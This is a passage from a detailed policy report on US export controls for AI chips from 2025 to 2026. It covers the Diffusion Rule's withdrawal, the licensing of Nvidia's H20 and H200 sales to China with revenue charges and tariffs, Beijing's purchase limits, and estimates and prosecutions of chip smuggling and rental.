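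Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had begun its campaign against a draft of the rule in December. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024), an executive vice president, called the plan the worst technology idea in the government's history, worse than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s scheme for encryption that the government could unlock. His fuller attack, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), said the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to China. He did not show how he reached that figure, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's exemption for 18 allies. Chinese chipmakers also could not yet meet demand even at home.

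Glueck was more persuasive about the burden on ordinary cloud services. He wrote that companies around the world use AI chips to detect fraud or recommend products, and that few commercial data centres meet the security standards the US government sets for its own sensitive data. He proposed regulating only the largest sites, which use so much power that "you can see them from Mars". That would have been simpler, but smugglers do not need a large site, and being able to see a data centre does not reveal who is renting its chips.

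European governments objected mainly to the list of allies, which included ten members of the European Union and left out 17, among them Poland, Portugal and Greece, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission said in its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that officials and researchers feared the rule could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule also divided NATO allies.

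BIS said it had chosen countries that guarded against diversion and whose companies would use AI to support shared security interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country, so the Polish government could not tell what it would have to change. Poland could try to double its cap by negotiating a security agreement with Washington, but it would still not have had Germany's unlimited access.

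ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that the cap also ignored a country's size. Fifty thousand H100s would have been one for every 13 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. Companies were building data centres quickly in Malaysia, and Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expected some of the planned capacity there to be stranded, in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. They also thought the rule would strengthen the biggest Western cloud companies. Yet Microsoft, one of those companies, asked the new administration in February to remove the caps on the middle tier, warning that countries in that tier would otherwise turn to China.

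Anthropic defended the rule in a submission to the government. It argued that America's lead in AI depended on its lead in compute, and that the rule would keep China from using powerful AI infrastructure in other countries. It asked for some changes, including a lower limit on purchases without a licence, because smugglers could exploit the existing one. Oracle had called the exception for these purchases almost meaningless because it was so small. Each company had a commercial interest in its position. Nvidia and Oracle wanted to sell or rent out chips abroad, while Anthropic competed with foreign developers who would use them.

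Both critics and supporters of the rule used DeepSeek's success to argue their case. Two weeks after R1 came out, Glueck (2025) criticized the rule again in *America Last?*, arguing that Beijing would spend whatever it took to lead in AI. If China could offer good models, and eventually good chips, a country short of American chips could turn to China instead. Supporters replied that if 2,048 chips could produce V3, it was more important than ever to stop chips from leaking to China. Their argument is sound, but it supports stricter checks on small orders, which the rule had largely left alone, more than caps on whole countries, which were aimed at much larger clusters.

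### Withdrawal and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the agency, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with other countries, and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" in its place. The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents warning companies about Huawei's AI chips, about helping Chinese developers train models for military use, and about signs of diversion.

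Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its newest GB300 chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi state, and several hundred thousand more over five years. Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. The Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licences for the whole country at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s until the end of 2027.

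Some large projects in the Gulf would have been possible under the old rule, since American cloud companies could have put up to 7% of their computing power in the UAE. The bigger change was that Trump's officials negotiated country by country and tied chips to investment, whereas the Biden administration had published one set of limits for the whole middle tier. The UAE, for example, agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built with American companies at home.

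David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if the United States refused to supply the Gulf, Huawei eventually would. He thought smuggling from such sites was unlikely, because AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tonnes and that an inspector can count. Critics worried about G42's past links with Chinese companies, which it said it had cut. They also objected to putting some of the world's largest clusters in countries outside the alliance system. Counting racks addresses the risk of stolen hardware, but it does not prevent a Chinese customer from renting the chips or resolve the Biden administration's concern about where the largest clusters are.

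The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements had suggested, because every large shipment still needed a licence. In September 2025, Microsoft obtained licences for its data centres in the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was far below 500,000 a year, but each company's allowance exceeded the old cap for a whole country.

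### A rule that stayed on the books

BIS had told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule but had not repealed it. The rule had formally taken effect in January 2025, so the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights remained in the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS had not said when it would issue a replacement or what the replacement would contain.

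Exporters could be fairly confident that BIS would not punish them for ignoring the caps. It was harder to know how to treat the parts of the rule that restated earlier policy or made trade easier, such as a new exception that let manufacturers send chips abroad for assembly or storage without a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear from May 2025 onwards whether some of these parts were still valid. While working on new rules, the Commerce Department had to deny reports that it was bringing the old one back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

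The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after promising to, as part of a new rule aimed mainly at remote access to chips. The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights, but kept the exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach that the Biden administration had given the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. A chip made in Taiwan with American machines therefore remains under US jurisdiction wherever it goes, even in countries for which BIS requires no licence.

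## April 2025 to November 2026: banning and then licensing Nvidia's sales to China

The second Trump administration dropped Biden's worldwide licensing plan because it wanted American companies to sell more chips abroad, but at first it reduced their sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Biden's officials had left unrestricted. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it decided to allow the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). By then the Chinese government was discouraging its own companies from buying.

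### The H20 ban

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

BIS acted by letter, as it had in August 2022, and left its published rules unchanged. The H20 still met every limit in those rules. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, neither of which the 2023 rule had limited. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the H20's fast connections had raised concerns about supercomputers, and that the Commerce Department had also restricted AMD's MI308.

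The case against selling the H20 to China had grown stronger since 2023. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 generate thousands of tokens before they answer, so developers could now improve a model's answers by using more compute for inference, which the H20 does well.

### Licences for a share of the revenue

On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would ease its limits on exports of rare-earth magnets. The government issued the licences in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

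Trump called the H20 "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025), which was fair for training but not for inference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the chips raised no security concerns and called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow (Fortune, 2025). His argument was hard to reconcile with the April ban. If the chips raised no security concerns, the government had little reason to require a licence, and a payment to the Treasury would not remove any concerns that did exist.

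Nvidia could have sold about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 without the ban, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that 15% of that would have been $1.1 billion. But the government never put the charge into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late August that officials had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving the money. Nvidia had its licences by then but had shipped nothing under them. It left the H20 out of its forecast, though it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune (2025).

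They did not ease. In the quarter to late October, Nvidia took in only about $50 million from the H20, 15% of which is $7.5 million. By then, US restrictions were no longer the main obstacle to sales.

### The argument for keeping China dependent

Huang, Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the right chip sales to China would make the United States safer. Earlier officials had treated each sale as a loss to American security that had to be weighed against the revenue.

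Huang's version was that few Chinese teams would rewrite their CUDA programs for Huawei's Ascend chips while they could buy Nvidia's. The programs and models they published would then run best on American hardware, which would give developers in other countries a reason to buy it too. Capital Brief reported that Kress made the same case to investors in August 2025, saying that Nvidia wanted "to win the support of every developer" and that American AI technology could become the world's standard.

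Sacks put more weight on Huawei's revenue, as critics of the 2022 rule had done. A company spends roughly the same amount designing a chip and its software whether it sells a hundred thousand or a million, so having the Chinese market to itself would help Huawei compete abroad. Nvidia could take some of that market from Huawei with a chip much less powerful than its best.

Lutnick was the bluntest, saying in July 2025 that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This revived the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, but with a different purpose. Washington would let China buy chips good enough to beat Huawei's but worse than those American companies could buy, and would raise the limit as both improved.

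Opponents said this misread the market. John Moolenaar of the House China Committee objected to the H20 decision within days. Chinese developers were short of compute, and Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand. Suppose Huawei can make 500,000 chips in a year and has buyers for a million. If Nvidia sells another 300,000, Huawei still sells every chip it makes, and China gets 800,000 chips instead of 500,000. Nvidia's sales would take customers from Huawei only if Chinese factories could already meet most of the demand.

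The opponents also repeated the earlier argument that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency anyway and could use subsidies and purchasing rules to guarantee customers for Chinese chips.

The scarcity argument is strong in the short term but weaker over several years, because Huawei and its suppliers decide how many factories to build partly by how many chips they expect to sell. Competition from Nvidia could also limit Huawei's prices, even while Huawei sells every chip it makes. But state support makes Chinese chipmakers less dependent on sales than ordinary companies, so Nvidia would probably have needed a large and lasting share of the market to discourage them from expanding. Getting that share depended on Chinese officials, and Lutnick had just told them that the US wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

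### Beijing tells companies not to buy

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to discuss whether anyone could track the H20 or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior Chinese leaders.

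Beijing soon discouraged purchases of other chips too. In September, regulators told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had also designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from early-stage projects.

### From the H20 to the H200

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. He had suggested that they might discuss Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200, but said afterwards that they had not. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%. He promised similar terms for AMD and Intel, but excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

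This was a much bigger change than the one in the summer. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely before April, and licensing it had only partly restored that freedom. The H200 has more than three times the TPP at which the 2023 rule presumed that license applications for China would be denied. It was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but Chinese companies had nothing as good for training.

### What the January 2026 rule required

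BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did not remove the need for a licence. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that met two limits:

- **Arithmetic:** a TPP below 21,000.
- **Memory:** a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, counting HBM and any other working memory attached to the chip.

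The rule named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is just under the first limit. BIS had learned from the H20 that arithmetic speed alone was a poor measure of a chip's value. But it set the memory bandwidth limit well above the H200's bandwidth, so that limit excluded only newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
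| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No, because Nvidia made it for China |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No, because it exceeds both limits |

The H20 failed a different condition, which required a chip to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The volume cap also depended on American sales. For the previous three years, Nvidia had designed weaker chips to fit each new limit. Now it could apply to sell China a standard product, but had no reason under this rule to design a special one.

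**The volume cap.** For each chip model, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count began when the model first went on sale, so Nvidia could use more than a year of past US shipments to justify new ones to China.

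**American supply.** The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. The condition resembled the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The Senate passed that proposal in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, but Congress later dropped it. The exporter's claim was hard to verify because TSMC makes Blackwell chips on much the same production lines as the H200, and only Nvidia and TSMC know what a line would otherwise have produced.

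A laboratory with no stake in the buyer or seller, and headquartered in the United States, had to check every shipment there before export. It could test a sample it chose, and had to confirm the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory and link speed.

**Customer checks.** The exporter had to confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user would receive the chips or use them remotely. It also had to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer vetted its own customers. If the buyer planned to rent out the chips, the exporter had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. A company renting out the chips also could not share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agreed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the checks on remote use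 a significant departure, because BIS had long held that providing access to a cloud service was not in itself an export.

These checks required exporters to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, which the Biden administration had thought impossible. Exporters had to do this using information from Chinese customers. BIS said it would routinely confirm the certifications, but its officials cannot freely inspect data centres in China. Morgan Lewis warned exporters that a customer's assurance would not protect them if other evidence suggested it was false.

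The rule also applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS could review case by case an application to send H200s to a Beijing data centre owned by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but it would still presume denial if the same chips were going to ByteDance's own data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials could inspect that site more easily. H200s going from Taiwan to a Chinese customer had to pass through the United States first, which made it possible to tax them.

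### Turning an export charge into a tariff

The original 15% charge faced two legal objections. First, the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. Second, even if the administration treated the charge as a side deal outside the licensing process, its authority to impose it was "murky", Thea Kendler, who had run export licensing policy under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025).

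The other problem was constitutional. The Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, such as docking at a public port, but the price has to reflect the service. In 1998, according to Tom's Hardware, the Supreme Court struck down a charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, which the government had called a user fee for maintaining harbours. The rate charged on the H20 was 120 times as high and was unrelated to BIS's cost of processing a licence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, judged the H20 charge likely unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

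H20s went to China from Taiwan without entering the United States, so the administration could argue in its defence that they were not "exported from any State". The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the clause covers such goods.

For the H200, the administration collected the money as an import tariff instead. On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) set a 25% duty on "a very narrow category" of chips, in practice mainly the H200 and MI325X. For an H200 worth $30,000, the process worked like this:

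1. Nvidia brings the chip from Taiwan to the United States for testing.
2. Customs collects $7,500. Chips for use in American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry or government are exempt, but a chip bound for China is not.
3. The laboratory tests the shipment, and Nvidia sends the results to BIS.
4. Nvidia exports the chip under its licence and does not get the $7,500 back.

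The last step matters because importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they later export, a refund called drawback. The proclamation ruled this out. Otherwise, the government would have had to return nearly all the duty when the chips left for China.

Vivian Dong, a lawyer at an AI safety advocacy group, argued in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the administration had simply moved collection of the money from export licensing to customs. She pointed out that the proclamation justified the tariff by American dependence on foreign chips, then exempted nearly every chip imported for American use. That left only chips in transit to China, which were in the United States because the BIS rule had routed them through it. In her view the tariff was a tax on exports, which only Congress could impose and the Export Clause might forbid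 altogether.

The government could answer that the duty applies to an import, whether or not BIS grants a licence, and that courts usually defer to presidents on national security. The tariff looks easier to defend than the 15% charge, because it rests on a statute that authorises action on imports. But sending the chips through the United States weakened the administration's other defence, because Nvidia was now exporting them from American soil. The Supreme Court has held that a tax's practical effect matters more than its label, and almost all the money the H200 tariff raised came from sales to China.

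Nvidia had the clearest grievance but little reason to sue, because keeping 75% of the revenue was better than getting none. Dong listed other possible plaintiffs, including American cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers and AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get more compute. She thought companies such as Huawei had the most straightforward case, because they would face new competition from Nvidia in China.

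### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

By May 2026, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, among them Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cited a *Financial Times* report that each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, or about a million in all. But each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which approved very few. In mid-July, an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

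Beijing eased its restrictions slightly that summer, letting ByteDance and Tencent each receive roughly 10,000 H200s. Regulators told buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), put the number stored there in early November at about 600,000. Together, those chips have the same TPP as about four million H20s.

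Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than their government allowed. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US still did not allow to be sold to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that met the export rules, with a total list price above $35 billion.

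Kress became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November 2026, when Huang resigned. The following week, on 17 November, she said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had little need to send more chips because so many were already waiting in Hong Kong.

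Nvidia could afford to stop, because licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. The H20 had made up roughly 10% in the quarter of the April 2025 ban. In August, Nvidia had forecast no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

### Did Beijing prove either side right?

Chinese officials seem to have agreed with Huang and Sacks that easy access to Nvidia's chips would hold back Chinese ones. That belief is the most natural explanation for why they blocked sales of chips that Chinese companies were willing to pay triple for. Selling the chips might have made China dependent on them, but Washington could not force the Chinese government to allow the sales.

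The way Beijing rationed the chips weakened the dependence argument even more. The technology publication *The Information* reported in July 2026 that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. China would import American chips for the work its own chips did badly, while Huawei and other domestic suppliers kept the customers they could already serve. Nvidia's sales would add to Chinese compute without taking much revenue from Huawei.

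The opponents were therefore right that an offer of better chips would not make Beijing give up on self-sufficiency. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that American policy made no difference to Beijing's choice. Until the controls began, Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, and their government let them. By the time Washington offered the H200, it had banned the H20 without warning, reversed the ban within months and announced that it hoped to get China addicted. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's supply might stop again. If the dependence strategy ever had a good chance, it was probably before 2022.

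The stockpile in Hong Kong also makes it harder to argue that each chip matters. Ten thousand H200s could repeat all of DeepSeek-V3's training in about 12 days, so even the small deliveries of 2026 were valuable to the companies that received them. Yet Beijing left 60 times as many in storage. It may have valued independence more than faster progress in AI, or used the delay as leverage in trade talks. It could also wait because its companies had other ways to use American chips. Dong noted that ByteDance was training models on computers it rented from Oracle in the United States.

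## Smuggling, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can still use them by buying smuggled ones in China, having a foreign subsidiary buy them, or renting time on chips that another company owns abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, and it may have given Chinese developers about as much compute as smuggling did, though politicians in Washington tend to describe all three routes as evasion.

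| Route | Owner of the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | Chinese buyer | Illegal | Illegal |
| Purchase for a Chinese company's data centre abroad | Chinese company | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Renting in a third country | Foreign company | Generally legal without a licence | Licence needed for large amounts |
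| Renting in the United States | American or other company | Generally legal | Generally legal |

In 2023, BIS closed the subsidiary route on paper by basing the licence requirement on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, but guidance can only explain existing rules, so the obligation still came from the 2023 rule.

Renting avoided the problem because the Chinese company never owned the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia that they used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). One ByteDance deployment in Malaysia was worth $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Nvidia defended such arrangements in a statement carried by Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips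 Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, saying the export rules allowed companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries "by design".

That was a fair description of US policy at the time. BIS could have limited rentals by attaching conditions to its export licences, but the Carnegie Endowment found that it had not used this power, probably because officials saw no imminent threat. Their view changed over the summer. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

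### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and published estimates differ widely. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers started from cases that journalists had reported and simulated many possible totals, varying the number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Taken at face value, the sellers' claims about stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

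Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total smuggled up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first took the number of chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, reduced it to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate equivalent to 530,000 H100s. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

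That range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown. Epoch thought it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of known cases. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves purchases by Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. No court has ruled on the allegations in either case.

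Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had reached a figure between the other two. The three estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the others probably did too.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
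| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts, from *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), measures the electricity the chips use and leaves out the H20 and other models that Nvidia designed for China. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts and one with eight B200s about 14, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, which would do the work of about 1.9 million H100s. Even 1.2 million is nearly twice Epoch's central estimate, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year. If SemiAnalysis included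 power for cooling, the number of chips would be smaller.

SemiAnalysis tracks chips from the factory to the data centre, and says that far more leave the factories than turn up in data centres outside China. Only its customers can see the full data, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives some supporting evidence from trade statistics. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan says it ships there. The main reason is that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures.

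Anyone may sell ordinary servers to China, but Nanos and colleagues argue that many of these servers were AI servers. Those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. They put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy about 27,500 servers, which would hold 220,000 chips and draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts. The public figures make large-scale smuggling hard to deny, but they account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and data that outsiders cannot check.

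None of these figures includes rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips they used abroad. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) said that smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute. Half of 2.8 million is 1.4 million, and subtracting Epoch's 660,000 leaves a little over 700,000 for rentals. This calculation is rough because the estimates have different dates and methods, but it suggests that a policy aimed only at smugglers would miss the rented chips, which are about half of the combined total.

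### The prosecutions

Prosecutors have to prove what happened to particular chips, so their cases give a much smaller but firmer total. The clearest result is a plea deal involving a man named Hsu and his company, Hao Global. Epoch counted 1,776 H100s in the case, about 0.3% of its central estimate, and noted that, according to the deal, they were believed to have reached China. When the Justice Department described the case in December 2025, Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

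The same announcement covered the arrests of Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. The Justice Department accused them of separately conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to get around the controls. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over exports that allegedly began in September 2023, according to the Justice Department.

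The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to ship servers worth "billions of dollars" to China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Chang was a fugitive. The indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company that passed many of them on. According to Epoch, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth had been diverted, so the amount is highly uncertain even in the best-documented case.

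On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed further charges (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed (AP, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Oreskovic reported that the charges add to the earlier allegations about Super Micro servers (*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Epoch had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate, so its list may count some chips twice if they overlapped.

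### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed started in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch cites. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was legal.

The smuggling allegation rests partly on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number found at its sites. When Nvidia listed the equipment there, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia's list didn't cover. Epoch's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China. The December charges are a more direct accusation but remain unproven.

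Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In November 2026 it emerged that Huang had not disclosed a personal relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Restores Jensen Huang as CEO as Investigation Continues* (2026).

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. NVIDIA said it had consulted senior US officials and was confident his return posed no risk to national security. Its independent directors are still investigating. The company has set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

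Members of two House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours on 1 December. Huang said in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and that he did not believe he had given its executive confidential information. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). As Meeks described it, the admission concerned Nvidia chips in general and did not settle whether Megaspeed had sent them.

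The government's handling of the case matters more for policy. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. But Nvidia says the department never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent a letter requiring a licence for sales to it. BIS had used such letters to restrict the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025, so it could have acted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. Grunewald adds that after the authorities in Singapore detained the executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed, and that the Justice Department later took over the case.

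There may have been good reasons for the delay, since investigators sometimes keep quiet so that a suspect does not destroy evidence. But if they suspected Megaspeed as early as 2024, as some accounts suggest, the company kept receiving chips for months while they watched. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on the case and asked for a list of every letter of this kind BIS has sent since January 2025.

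### A small agency

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, including about $55 million for enforcing export controls. Megaspeed alone had bought Nvidia hardware worth 24 times the whole budget. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. It also found that enforcement funding had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on controls on Russia and AI chips since 2022. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, an increase of 64%.

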